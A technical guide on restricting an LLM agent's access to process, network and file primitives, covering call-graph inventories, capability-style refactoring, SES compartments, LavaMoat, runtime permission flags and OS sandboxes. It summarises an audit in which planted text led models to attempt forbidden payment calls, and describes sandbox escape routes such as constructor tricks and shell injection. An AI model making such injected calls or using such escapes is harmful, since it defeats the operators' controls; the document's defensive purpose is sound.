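Researchers measure the omissions by running a program, recording its calls and checking what share of them appear in the static graph. This share is the graph's recall. The recording is also incomplete, because it covers only the code that ran.

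Chakraborty and colleagues tested JavaScript analyses on ten versions of a to-do list application, most of them built with different web frameworks. Average recall was 37% for an analysis that did only limited tracking of functions passed between other functions, and 76% for a fuller version. Property names computed at run time, as in `tools[call.name]`, caused 70% of the calls the fuller version missed. A backward search from `exec` may therefore stop at `runTests` without showing that the model can call it. The team should manually mark every function in the tool table as callable by the model.

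Information from running code can fill some of these gaps. *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) used a form of execution to infer likely values for computed property names. On 36 JavaScript projects, average recall rose from 75.9% to 88.1% with almost no loss of precision, but roughly one recorded call in eight was still missing.

Accuracy figures for Python call graphs depend heavily on the test. In a comparison in *CPyGraph* (2026), the call-graph generator PyCG gave sound results for 103 of 112 small test programs. *DyPyBench* (2024) reports a recall of only 49% for PyCG on 39 real projects, but this understates how well it finds paths to dangerous primitives. Methods of built-in types, such as `"abc".strip()`, made up 59% of the missing called functions, and they don't lead to starting a process or opening a connection.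 About 12% of the mismatches were differences in how the two tools named a function.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured how often a tool wrongly reports that nothing reaches a function, which is more relevant to an inventory. They used Joern, an open-source code analyser, on two Python command-line programs. In the terminal recorder asciinema, Joern's graph had no path from the program's entry points to 123 functions, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, a tool for finding subdomains, 19 of 24 such functions ran. They chose programs where Joern disagreed with a hand-built call graph, so the error rates don't represent Python programs in general.

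The pattern of errors matters more than the rates. In asciinema, adding four missing edges to Joern's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Three of the edges were in the code that looks up a subcommand and runs it, which works much like an agent's tool dispatcher. The fourth led to `pty.record`, which the program calls through a parameter with a default value. A security scanner had flagged a possible command injection in `pty.record`, and a team that trusted Joern's graph would have dismissed the warning because the function appeared unreachable.

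They also tried marking results as "unknown" instead of "not reachable" when there were warning signs near the function, such as very few recorded calls in its file. This rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong results in asciinema but none of the five that concerned security warnings. In the dispatcher's case, the missing edge was several calls away, so signs near the function couldn't reveal it.

Analysers would be more useful if they reported where they may miss calls. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, added such warnings to three Java analysers. They compared static call graphs with recorded runs and had a language model suggest why each call was missing from the static graph. They kept an explanation only if a run-time check, a small test program and a warning placed in the analyser's own code all supported it. On programs not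 used in this process, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the unsoundness.

A coding agent then used the reports to try to rewrite the patterns behind 47 missing calls and succeeded for 30. The same idea applies to JavaScript, where a `switch` statement that names each tool function is longer than `tools[call.name]`, but ordinary call-graph analysis can resolve its calls.

The team can also add a hook around the functions in `child_process` that logs the call stack each time the agent starts a process during the test suite. Every logged stack belongs in the inventory, and any that the static search missed shows where the graph may be incomplete. An empty log is only weak evidence that no other paths exist, since the tests may never run the relevant code.

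### Installed packages

Packages can contain far more code than the application that uses them. The React to-do list in Chakraborty and colleagues' study has 383 lines of its own and 24,472 lines of framework and library code. Analysing all the code together can take too much time or memory. The study's fuller analysis ran out of memory at 64 GB on Juice Shop, a larger web application. In *DyPyBench*, PyCG ran out of time or memory or crashed on 11 of 50 projects.

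As a quick first pass, the team can run the direct-use search on all installed packages, including indirect dependencies, and list which of its own modules import a package with a match. This list overstates the problem, because a package with one call to `spawn` may export dozens of functions that never use it. A call graph of that package alone can show which exported functions lead to the primitive.

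Google's open-source tool Capslock automates this kind of search for packages written in Go. It follows calls from a package, through its dependencies, to privileged operations in the standard library, and reports categories such as network access or starting programs. Comparing the reports for two versions of a package shows whether an update has added a capability. Because Capslock also relies on a static call graph, a clean report is weaker evidence than a reported path. Some packages also contain compiled native code, which an analyser for the package's main language can't follow. The inventory should mark the operations this code can reach as unknown.

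### Analysers written for agents

General-purpose analysers don't recognise which functions are agent tools. Several research systems add this ability, and their results give some idea of how large an inventory becomes.

Cui's AgentSecGraph starts from each sensitive operation and searches backwards for a source, such as a tool argument, and a possible guard, such as an allowlist. In AgentSecBench, a collection of 67 agent repositories, it found 23,866 candidate operations. It traced 41.15% of them back to a source and found a possible guard for 12.88%.

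On average, that is about 356 candidates per repository, which would take a reviewer about 30 hours at five minutes each. Reviewing only the candidates with a recovered source would take about 12 hours, but it isn't safe to skip the rest. The analysis mostly looks within single functions, and for TypeScript and JavaScript it matches text patterns with limited knowledge of the program's structure. Failure to recover a source is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Recovery rates also varied widely by type, from 84.14% for file writes to 1.87% for browser control. At the collection's average density, a small agent with 60 source files would contain about 38 candidates, which would take roughly three hours to review.

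Most candidates will probably be legitimate. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in 13 repositories and confirmed one vulnerability. One more case awaited disclosure, and the other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on their use. The sample wasn't random, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for agents in general, but it illustrates why an inventory should record guards as well as calls.

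Cui also measured how much of the relevant context different views of a candidate preserve. In nine held-out cases, a view with only the sensitive operation kept 20.0% of that context, and the full graph kept 91.1%. The smaller view leaves out sources and guards by design, so a large gap was inevitable. The result supports recording sources and guards, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities or paths AgentSecGraph finds.

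*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for Python agents and a benchmark with 42 known vulnerabilities. The paper reports that the scanner found 40 of them, a recall of 95.24%, with six false alarms, while Semgrep found ten, or 23.8%.

Much of this difference is unrelated to paths through code. Ten of the 42 entries are flaws in MCP configuration files and twelve are exposed credentials. Semgrep found none of the configuration flaws and one of the credentials. If the two groups don't overlap, it found nine of the remaining 20 entries, which is considerably better than its overall rate. The 29.7% for Bandit, a Python security linter, isn't directly comparable either, because it is 11 out of 37 entries. 11 out of 42 would be 26.2%.

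The benchmark also doesn't show that Agent Audit would find `runCommand`. Agent Audit's data-flow analysis stops at function boundaries, so in a Python version of the example, it wouldn't connect the tool's argument to the command inside the wrapper. It could still flag the wrapper's own code, because it treats function parameters as sources. But findings in ordinary functions start with a confidence of 0.55, compared with 0.90 inside a tool function, and Agent Audit issues a warning only at 0.60 or above. A finding in a dangerous wrapper could therefore start out as only an information notice.

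ACaM, by Santra and colleagues, follows calls out of each tool and assigns the tool all the code it can reach, so a helper that two tools share counts for both. Static analysis then fills in 19 properties, such as whether the tool starts processes, runs generated code or may leak a secret. A language model fills in only the values that can't be determined from the code structure. For example, static analysis can find a condition that depends on `user.role`, and the model judges whether it is a permission check. The model can't change anything that static analysis has established, and any value still unresolved is set to UNKNOWN.

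ACaM also connects tools through shared data. In one example, `get_news` stores an access token in a shared dictionary, and `sync_prefs` sends the whole dictionary to another server. Each function looks harmless alone, but together they leak the token. Examining one tool at a time would miss this, so the inventory should also list variables and files that one tool writes and another reads.

Santra and colleagues compared ACaM's output with hand-made labels for 24 agents, using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported values that are right with the share of true values found. ACaM scored 0.983, its static part alone scored 0.934, and the best set-up using only a language model for each agent averaged 0.814. In a separate test on planted leaks, language models usually identified the start and end of each path correctly, but the sequence of calls in between was wrong or incomplete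 in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. These results suggest that it is better to have a model interpret paths an analyser has found than to have it list the paths itself. They should be read with some caution, because 14 of the 24 agents were copies of the other ten with flaws that Santra and colleagues had planted.

The test on 43 unmodified agents is more convincing. Santra and colleagues checked all 123 of the most severe paths in the source code and wrote working exploits for ten findings. An analysis took about a minute and cost $0.77 per agent on average. But ACaM reads only Python and does not cover deliberately obfuscated code.

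None of the three systems supports TypeScript well. The team with the 60-module agent would do better to use CodeQL, which follows values across functions, and write its own short list of sources. The agent has two tools, so that list contains only the arguments of `runTests` and `fetchPage`.

### Recording who needs each path

The analysis supplies the path and the values that travel along it. It can't supply the reason the path exists, so somebody who knows the feature has to add that. For the example agent, the inventory might begin like this:

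| Path | Values from the model | Who needs it and why |
|---|---|---|
| `runTests` → `runCommand` → `exec` | The whole command | `run_tests`, to start one of two test suites |
| `trimLog` → `runCommand` → `exec` | None | The log trimmer, to print the commit hash |
| `fetchPage` → `http-client.ts` → `fetch` | The address | `fetch_page`, to read documentation |
| `askModel` → `http-client.ts` → `fetch` | Earlier output in the request body | The harness, to contact one provider |
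| `listChanges` → Git package → `child_process` | Unknown | No owner found |

The last column should describe the need as narrowly as possible. "Runs commands" would justify everything `runTests` can do now, while "starts one of two test suites" shows that the path gives the feature more power than it uses. The team can remove that excess when it restricts access inside the program.

Reviewers should base each entry on the code, even when a tool has a clear description. Santra and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10% to 13% of MCP tool descriptions didn't match the implementation. Each entry should state whether its evidence is a static path, a recorded run or a reviewer's reading. If the team can't determine what reaches a primitive, as with the Git package above, it should write "unknown" and keep the entry open, because leaving the row out would make an unexamined package look safe.

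## Removing access inside the program

The inventory shows that `runTests` and `trimLog` can both run any command, which is more power than either needs. The team can remove the excess power by changing which references each module holds. This approach comes from the object-capability model, in which code can act on something only if it holds a reference to it.

### How code obtains a reference

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that ran several programs at once. In that design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read but not write. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it can't name an object that isn't on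 the list.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, sets out the same idea for the objects inside a program. In his model, an object such as the log trimmer can obtain a reference to another, such as `exec`, in only four ways:

1. It holds the reference from the start.
2. It creates the other object itself.
3. Its creator already has the reference and builds it in.
4. Code that has references to both passes one to the other, for example as a function argument.

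If the log trimmer starts without a reference to `exec`, and no other code passes it one, it can never call `exec`.

This guarantee depends on the language closing every other route. Code must not be able to turn a number into a pointer, as C++ allows, read another object's private state, or share global variables that any code can change. The loader, which turns source code into running code, must not supply power of its own. Miller calls a name that the loader connects to a source of power that nobody passed in a "magic name", and gives Unix system calls and some of Java's system classes as examples.

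By this definition, `node:child_process` is a magic name. When the log trimmer uses that name in an import, Node.js supplies `exec`, even if the rest of the program has withheld it.

Miller also distinguishes permission, which is a direct reference, from authority, which is any ability to cause an effect, including through other objects. A tool that holds `runSuite` has no permission to use `exec`, but it has the authority to start two test suites. Following references alone cannot show that `runSuite` won't pass `exec` itself to the tool. A reviewer has to read the function to rule that out, which is practical only if the functions that hold `exec` are few and short.

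### Narrowing the example agent

The refactoring takes four steps:

1. Stop exporting `runCommand` from `process-runner.ts`, the owner module.
2. Export one narrow function for each need in the inventory.
3. Pass these functions to the tools as arguments when the program starts.
4. Put the owner module in its own package, so that other modules can't easily import its internal files.

Before the change, the test tool imports the broad wrapper for itself:

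```ts
// tools/run-tests.ts
import { runCommand } from "../process-runner.ts";

export const runTests = (args: { command: string }) =>
  runCommand(args.command);
```

Afterwards it imports nothing and receives `runSuite` from `main.ts`, the file that starts the program. The `suites` map is the one shown earlier, with two fixed commands.

```ts
// process-runner.ts
export function runSuite(name: string) {
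  const command = suites.get(name);
  if (command === undefined) throw new Error("Unknown test suite");
  return new Promise<SuiteResult>((resolve) => {
    exec(command, (error, stdout, stderr) =>
      resolve({ passed: error === null, output: stdout + stderr }));
  });
}

// tools/run-tests.ts
export const makeRunTests = (runSuite: RunSuite) =>
  (args: { suite: string }) => runSuite(args.suite);

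// main.ts
const tools = {
  run_tests: makeRunTests(runSuite),
  fetch_page: makeFetchPage(fetchDocs),
};
```

The log trimmer needs only a string, not a function. The owner module can export `currentCommit()`, which takes no arguments, and `main.ts` can call it once and pass the result to the log trimmer. In Miller's model, strings and numbers are data, which provide information but no access.

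The same approach applies to `http-client.ts`. `fetchDocs` accepts only addresses on a list of documentation sites. The harness receives `postToProvider(body)`, which has no address parameter because the agent uses only one provider.

All the power now passes through `main.ts`, so a reviewer can read that file to see what each tool gets. Miller recommends the same arrangement for a hypothetical e-mail program, whose start-up module should do little more than import the main modules and give each its share of the program's power. A mistake in a start-up file like this can expose everything, which is a good reason to keep it short.

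The team can also grant access for a limited time. In the caretaker pattern, which Miller takes from Redell's 1974 work, the tool receives a small function that forwards calls to `runSuite` only while a private flag is on. `main.ts` controls the flag and turns it off when the task ends. The tool still has the function, but calling it now produces an error.

### Any module can still import the primitive

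This refactoring replaces the broad wrapper, which the lint rules couldn't detect, with narrower functions passed as arguments. In plain Node.js, however, passing functions this way is only a convention, because the log trimmer can still import `exec` directly from `node:child_process`.

Any Python module can run `import subprocess`, so removing the name from one module's scope doesn't help much. Once any part of the program has loaded `subprocess`, other code can also list the classes Python has in memory and find the one that starts processes.

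Package boundaries protect the owner module's files. Suppose the team moves `process-runner.ts` into a package with a second, internal file that contains `runCommand`. An `exports` field in the package's `package.json` can list the files other code may import. According to Node.js' *Modules*, importing any other file by package name fails with `ERR_PACKAGE_PATH_NOT_EXPORTED`.

The Node.js documentation describes the encapsulation that a package's export map provides as "not a strong encapsulation", because code can still load an internal file through its absolute path. A relative path into the package's folder works too. Patterns in the map can also expose more files than the team intended, since `*` matches nested folders. A package that exports `./features/*.js` exposes every `.js` file under `features/internal` unless it excludes that folder with a `null` entry.

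Go and the build tool Bazel have stricter boundaries. Go refuses to build code that imports a package from a directory named `internal` unless the importing code is inside that directory's parent. In Bazel, each build target can list the packages allowed to depend on it, and the build fails if any other package does. Either mechanism could limit a broad wrapper to one or two callers. But they control dependencies between parts of the repository, not on the standard library, so a Go package that can't import the team's process runner can still import `os/exec`.

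To remove access rather than rely on convention, the team has to either make the language environment block imports of the built-in module or run the process without permission to carry out the operation.

### Denying the import with SES

The SES library adds Hardened JavaScript, a restricted execution environment, to ordinary JavaScript engines. It is part of Endo, an open-source project for running JavaScript with limited powers. The wallet developer MetaMask and the blockchain company Agoric use the library in production, according to its documentation, *SES*.

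SES relies on two functions. `lockdown()` freezes the objects that all JavaScript code shares, such as the built-in methods of arrays, so that one module can't alter them to interfere with another. `Compartment` creates a separate environment for running code, with its own global object and module system. A new compartment has no `fetch` and no other function from the host. Whoever creates it also supplies the hook that answers its imports:

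```js
lockdown();

const toolCode = new Compartment({
  resolveHook,
  importHook: async (specifier) => {
    if (!toolFiles.has(specifier)) {
      throw new Error(`Import denied: ${specifier}`);
    }
    return { source: await compileModule(specifier) };
  },
  __options__: true,
});
```

`toolFiles` is the team's list of modules that may run in the compartment. If the log trimmer imports `node:child_process`, SES passes that name to the hook, which refuses it. The hook also refuses a dynamic import of that module, even if the code computes the name, because the hook receives the finished name while the program runs. Code created with `eval` or the `Function` constructor also runs within the compartment, so it has no more access than the code that created it.

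Calling `lockdown()` alone doesn't restrict the log trimmer, because it leaves all the powerful objects in the program's original global scope. The team also has to load the 58 ordinary modules (57 if that count includes `main.ts`) into compartments and keep only `main.ts` and the two owner modules outside. `main.ts` then passes `runSuite` into the compartment as an argument, which becomes the only way for code there to start a process.

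Home-made isolation tends to fail at this hand-over. In ordinary JavaScript, every function gives access to the `Function` constructor, which turns a string into code. Code that received only `runSuite` could therefore call `runSuite.constructor("return process")()` and obtain Node.js' `process` object from outside its environment. `lockdown()` prevents this by replacing the constructor reachable from functions with one that only throws errors.

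### LavaMoat policies for installed packages

LavaMoat is an open-source set of tools that uses SES to limit what installed packages can do. It runs each package in its own compartment and gives it the access set out in a policy file. According to LavaMoat's *Using Policies*, the file lists the globals, built-in modules and other packages that each package may use, and whether it may load compiled native code.

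To set up LavaMoat, the team runs `lavamoat app.js --autopolicy`, which scans the installed packages and lists the powers they currently use. The team reviews this list, records any changes in a separate override file, and from then on starts the agent with `lavamoat app.js`.

The generated policy needs review because it permits whatever the packages already do. In the inventory, a Git package reaches `child_process` and nobody knows who needs it. The first policy would grant it that access if the scan detected the use. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* warns that the initial policy provides no security on its own.

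An override also has to name the same entry that the generated policy grants. If the policy grants the Git package `child_process.execFile`, an override that sets `child_process` to `false` doesn't remove the access, because the more specific entry still permits it. The override has to set `child_process.execFile` itself to `false`. Similarly, if the policy grants all of `child_process`, denying one function within it has no effect.

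Some policy entries give more power than their names suggest. A package may need only `process.env` to read a setting, but the scan can't always tell and may grant the whole `process` object. In recent versions of Node.js, the package can then call `process.getBuiltinModule("node:child_process")` to get the module without importing it. A reviewer who looks only for `child_process` in the policy would miss this. If a package legitimately needs to start processes, LavaMoat doesn't cover the commands it runs.

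LavaMoat's policy applies only to dependencies, so the agent's own 60 modules keep full access. Moving the tools into separate packages might bring them under the policy, but the team would need to confirm this by adding a forbidden import and checking that it is blocked. Compartments are the more direct way to restrict the agent's own code.

The table compares what each method changes for the log trimmer, or for similar code in another language.

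| Method | What it blocks | Can the log trimmer still load the process module? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions as arguments | Nothing by itself | Yes |
| Node.js export map | Imports of unlisted files by package name | Yes |
| Go `internal` directory | Imports from outside the parent directory | Yes |
| Bazel visibility | Dependencies on targets that don't allow them | Yes |
| SES compartment | Every host function or module the team doesn't supply | No |
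| LavaMoat policy | Powers that the policy doesn't grant to an installed package | Yes, because it is the agent's own code |

### Costs in refactoring and compatibility

Passing functions as arguments takes the least work. In the example agent, it affects the two owner modules, `main.ts`, the two tools, the log trimmer and the code that calls the model. Any function between `main.ts` and a tool may also need an extra parameter. A unit test can then pass a fake `runSuite` instead of starting a process. Miller reports, from what he describes as anecdotal evidence, that programmers who learned this style often kept using it where security didn't matter because it made their programs more modular.

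The agent also loses some flexibility. Previously, the model could run a single test file by writing the command itself, but now a developer has to add a function for that and decide which files it accepts.

An export map is easy to add to a new package, but adding one to an existing package can break code that depends on it. Every import of an unlisted file stops working, including imports of `package.json`. The team can avoid this by first listing every file that other code already imports, then shortening the list in a later major version.

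SES places more restrictions on the code. Most existing libraries run on it, according to its documentation, but a library that modifies JavaScript's built-in objects after `lockdown()` will fail. Compartments also disable `Date.now` and `Math.random` unless the team supplies them, because programs can use the clock and random numbers as covert channels. An agent's retry code commonly uses both to measure time limits and vary the delay between attempts. TypeScript modules also need to be compiled to JavaScript before they can run.

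LavaMoat's Node.js runtime replaces the loader for CommonJS, JavaScript's older module format. The example agent uses the newer `import` syntax, so the team would probably have to compile it to CommonJS. LavaMoat suggests patching dependencies that don't work under its restrictions. Its debug mode makes errors easier to read but turns off some protections, so it is unsuitable for production. Each dependency update can also change the policy and require another review.

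A team can convert its code gradually. Miller argues that old components can run unmodified inside a restricted environment, as long as they don't need to divide their power further among their own parts. An application's framework code could share one compartment, while each new tool gets its own.

### How a narrow function becomes a broad one

The earlier version of `runSuite` accepted only two names, but it still let callers run other programs because it ended with `return exec(command)`. `exec` returns an object that represents the running process, and that object's class can start other processes. For example, a caller could run `git status` by writing `new child.constructor().spawn({ file: "git", args: ["git", "status"] })`. SES doesn't prevent this, because the team chose to pass the caller an object that exposes the class. Freezing the object with SES' `harden` function doesn't help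 either, since a frozen object's methods still work. The newer `runSuite` returns only a true-or-false value and some text.

Browsers have many such objects. One example from LavaMoat is `document.querySelector`, which finds an element on a page. The element has a property that gives access to the whole document, and the document gives access to the browser window and all its global functions. Before a function is exported, its return value and what it passes to callbacks are therefore worth checking, along with the arguments it accepts.

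If the returned objects are too complicated to replace with plain data, Miller's membrane pattern can help. A caretaker forwards calls to one object, while a membrane also wraps every object that crosses the boundary in either direction, so the caller never receives an unwrapped one. Membranes are harder to write and slow down each call. Miller says his short version has the right security properties but isn't yet efficient enough for practical use.

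Even specialists in object-capability programming can leave gaps. Miller and Marc Stiegler used a language designed for that style to build the DarpaBrowser, an experimental web browser meant to confine a malicious page renderer, but a security review by David Wagner and Dean Tribble reported many vulnerabilities.

A function can also gain power gradually. Suppose a developer wants `run_tests` to run one test at a time and adds a second parameter, `filter`, which `runSuite` appends to the command. Because `exec` uses a shell, a filter that contains a semicolon followed by another command runs that command too. The change is one line in a file that the lint rules exempt, and it doesn't affect any imports or `main.ts`. But the tool that already had `runSuite` can now run any command. Reviewers should therefore treat a new parameter on an owner module's function as giving more power to all its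 callers.

### Permitted calls with the wrong values

Norm Hardy discovered that users could make the Tymshare compiler write to the billing file, and he named this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. The compiler was a deputy for both the user and the operators, but it didn't keep their rights separate.

Semgrep explains that in a capability system, the operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the output file. The user has no capability for the billing file, so they could not give the compiler one.

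This solution doesn't fully carry over to an agent, because a model can't hold a reference to an account or a file. It can only give a name, so a function in the harness has to look up the account or file and check whether this user may use it in this task.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether common agent software checks the actual argument values of each tool call against fixed rules before execution, without using a model, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. The June 2026 audit covered the public source code of three products at fixed versions: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

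LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools the agent can use, but none of them checks the argument values by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by the name the model gave and run it with the model's arguments. A schema may check the arguments' types, but an attacker's account number and the merchant's are both valid strings. Stripe's toolkit also limits which kinds of action an agent may perform and what its access key allows. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model supplies.

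In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain carried it out against a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, refused the same call because the operator's list of allowed accounts contained only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

ScopeGate refuses any tool that isn't in its policy. For the tools it allows, it compares restricted arguments with lists of permitted values. For payments, it checks that the amount is a finite number between zero and a limit. Actions with side effects may also need a key that prevents accidental repeats. ScopeGate treats any error as a refusal.

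These tests produced no bypasses:

| Test | Forbidden calls | Allowed through |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared variations, such as invisible characters and wrong data types | 48 | 0 |
| A model that saw each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| A payment agent running on Latam-GPT | 10 | 0 |

The results come from the control's designer. Some are close to guaranteed, since a program that allows only one account number will refuse every other number. The prepared variations still exposed a mistake in an earlier version, whose check for amounts above the limit let NaN through. NaN is a special value meaning "not a number" in JavaScript and many other languages, and every greater-than comparison with it is false.

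ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten calls are too few to say much about false refusals. The true false-refusal rate could still be around one in four.

Mellafe Zuvic estimated how often models would attempt forbidden calls, using a benchmark in which planted text presents the forbidden action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of cases on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The test environment blocked the actions, so these figures measure attempts rather than successful attacks. They come from one author's collection of single-turn scenarios, and individual models varied widely. Even so, an operator who uses a cheap model for routine traffic has little reason to expect it to avoid forbidden calls.

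The three products are designed to leave the check to the developer who builds the agent, so the audit doesn't show a bug in them, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim one. The paper uses "capability gating" to mean choosing an agent's tools, which is different from Miller's sense of capabilities. A refund function that accepts any amount and any account would be too broad by Miller's standard as well.

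A narrow function can include the missing check, as `runSuite` does with its lookup in `suites`. For values that differ between users, `main.ts` can build the function at the start of each session. A payout function that already contains the merchant's verified account doesn't need an account parameter, so the model can't supply a false account. If the model must choose a value, such as a refund amount, the function has to check it against a limit.

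These limits work only if the model can't influence them. Mellafe Zuvic excludes any policy value that comes from model output, even indirectly. The example agent would break this rule if the team gave it a tool for editing project files. `runSuite("unit")` runs `npm run test:unit`, and npm reads the command from `package.json`. A model that can edit that file can choose what `runSuite` executes, although neither tool alone accepts a command. Moving the full command into `process-runner.ts` and blocking edits to that file would close this route. But the model could still edit the tests, which the test runner executes with all the powers of its process.

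## Removing access from the running process

An SES compartment can keep `exec` away from the log trimmer, but it doesn't affect the tests that `process-runner.ts` starts. An operating system grants permissions to processes, not modules. When a program tries to open a file or connect to a server, the system checks which process made the request and which user it runs as, so it can't distinguish `http-client.ts` from the log trimmer. Language runtimes usually work the same way. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, all code on one thread has the same privileges. Without compartments, the team therefore has to split the program to limit a primitive to one tool.

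The available restrictions differ mainly in what enforces them. Ordinary JavaScript in the same process enforces the weakest, and a hypervisor outside the restricted operating system enforces the strongest.

### Blocking calls inside the language runtime

A start-up script can replace dangerous functions before the rest of the program loads. For example, it could replace `spawn` with a function that throws an error. The script also has to replace every other function that can start a process. Replacing `spawn` alone leaves `exec` working, because `exec` doesn't use the replaced property.

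Node.js also has a flag, `--disallow-code-generation-from-strings`, that makes `eval` and `new Function` throw an error. According to Node.js' *Command-line API*, the flag doesn't affect `node:vm`.

Neither method restricts a child process written in another language. They are still useful against mistakes.

### Permission flags in Node.js and Deno

The Node.js permission model checks calls in the runtime. With `--permission` on, the log trimmer can still import `spawn`, but calling it throws `ERR_ACCESS_DENIED`, even if the code has renamed it. The permission model also blocks worker threads and native addons by default.

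Node.js added `--allow-net` in version 25.0.0. The Node.js 24.19.0 documentation doesn't list the network among the features that `--permission` restricts, so `fetch` remains available to every module on that version.

To find out which permissions a program needs, the team can first run it with `--permission-audit`, which reports violations without blocking them. A program can also give up a permission after start-up with `process.permission.drop()`. According to Node.js, dropping a permission is irreversible, but it doesn't close open files or connections, or stop running child processes.

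Child processes inherit these restrictions only if they run Node.js. The function `fork` passes the permission flags as arguments, while `spawn` puts them in the environment variable `NODE_OPTIONS`. A Python test suite, for example, ignores that variable and runs with all the user's permissions. Any program that runs between the parent and a Node.js child can also change the variable. Worker threads receive the parent's flags by default, but code that creates a worker can replace them, so a team that grants `--allow-worker` should test what its workers can do.

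Node.js documents further gaps. Symbolic links can lead out of a permitted folder, and code can use already-open files without a new check.

Deno denies access to files, the network, environment variables and subprocesses unless the user grants it. It can limit network access to particular hosts, as in `--allow-net=docs.example.com`, whereas Node.js documents `--allow-net` only as an on-off switch. Deno checks permissions for an `import()` whose module name the program computes, but not when it loads modules with fixed names. It places no special limits on `eval`, because the generated code has the same permissions as the code that called it.

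Deno's restrictions on a program do not apply to its subprocesses, which have their own permissions. If the subprocess is another copy of Deno, the caller can start it with full access. Deno's documentation therefore advises treating `--allow-run`, which permits subprocesses, as equivalent to `--allow-all` when deciding whether to trust the code. The same advice applies to `--allow-ffi`, which permits native libraries. Even limiting `--allow-run` to a list of approved programs gives little protection if the process can write to the directory that contains them.

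An agent that runs tests needs `--allow-run`, so running all 60 modules in one Deno process would remove most of the sandbox's protection. Deno can give a web worker fewer permissions than the main program, but for untrusted code Deno recommends also using an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine or similar environment.

### Splitting the example agent into three processes

Moving code into a new process removes no permissions by itself. The new process normally runs as the same user, and Node.js gives it a copy of the parent's environment variables, which may include the model provider's key. But the team can restrict each process differently, and no process holds references to another's functions.

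The example agent needs a planning process, a test-running process and a fetching process. The ordinary modules, including the log trimmer and the code that interprets model output, stay in the planning process. `process-runner.ts` moves into the test-running process, and `http-client.ts` moves into the fetching process.

| Process | Can start programs | Network access | File access | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
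| Planning | No | None | Reads its own code | None |
| Test-running | Yes | None | Reads its own code and system tools, writes to a copy of the project | None |
| Fetching | No | Documentation sites and the model's provider | Reads its own code | Provider key |

The planning process can't start the other two, so `main.ts` becomes a small launcher. It starts each process with its own restrictions, connects them with pipes and forwards messages between them. Because it can still start programs, it should do nothing with a message except check its type and pass it on.

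Node.js flags are enough for a first version of the planning and fetching processes:

```sh
node --permission --allow-fs-read=/srv/agent/planner/ \
  /srv/agent/planner/main.js

node --permission --allow-fs-read=/srv/agent/fetcher/ --allow-net \
  /srv/agent/fetcher/main.js
```

If the launcher runs under the permission model, its children may inherit `--allow-child-process`. As a precaution, the planning process can drop the child-process and network permissions before it loads any other module, and the fetching process can drop the child-process permission in the same way.

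The messages look like this:

| Sender and receiver | Message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to test-running | `{ "type": "run_suite", "suite": "unit" }` | Whether the tests passed, and their output |
| Planning to fetching | `{ "type": "fetch_docs", "url": "..." }` | Page text |
| Planning to fetching | `{ "type": "ask_model", "body": "..." }` | The model's answer |
| Test-running to planning, once at the start | `{ "type": "commit", "hash": "..." }` | None |

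These are the narrow functions from the previous section, expressed as data. JSON can't carry a function or a live object, so `runSuite`'s return value can no longer leak the ability to start processes. The receiver still has to check each request, or it can become a confused deputy. The test-running process looks up `suite` in its fixed list, and the fetching process compares `url` with its approved addresses. Both should also limit message size.

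The planning process should treat every reply as untrusted, including test results, since a hostile test could forge a pass.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the fetching process handles text from the web while holding the provider key, so a serious bug in its page parser could expose the key. Using separate processes for documentation and the provider would avoid this.

The second weakness is that a process without special permissions can call `process._debugProcess()` to make another Node.js process open its debugging interface, if both run as the same operating-system user. The Node.js project recommends using separate users or operating-system isolation to prevent this.

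### Limits enforced by the operating system

The test-running process needs stronger limits, because it starts programs that may be written in any language. With Landlock, seccomp and macOS sandbox profiles, the operating system's kernel enforces the restrictions. Every program that a restricted process starts inherits them and can't remove them. Programs started inside a container or virtual machine likewise stay inside it.

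| Mechanism | What it can deny | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock, on Linux | Access to files outside chosen directories, and TCP connections on newer kernels | Some file operations, such as reading a file's size |
| seccomp, on Linux | Particular system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel | File paths, which its filters can't read |
| Seatbelt, on macOS | File and network operations that a profile forbids | Anything the profile permits |
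| Container | Files that aren't mounted and networks that aren't connected | Attacks on the kernel, which it shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | Access to the host, through a separate kernel and a hypervisor | Shared folders and permitted connections |

These mechanisms often work together. The Linux kernel's documentation describes seccomp as a tool for building sandboxes, not a sandbox in itself. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines seccomp with bubblewrap on Linux, a program that gives a process its own view of files and the network. On macOS, Codex runs commands under a Seatbelt profile.

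On a typical Linux system, the launcher could start the test-running process like this:

```sh
bwrap --unshare-all --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  --ro-bind /srv/agent/runner /runner \
  --bind /srv/project-copy /project --chdir /project \
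  node /runner/main.js
```

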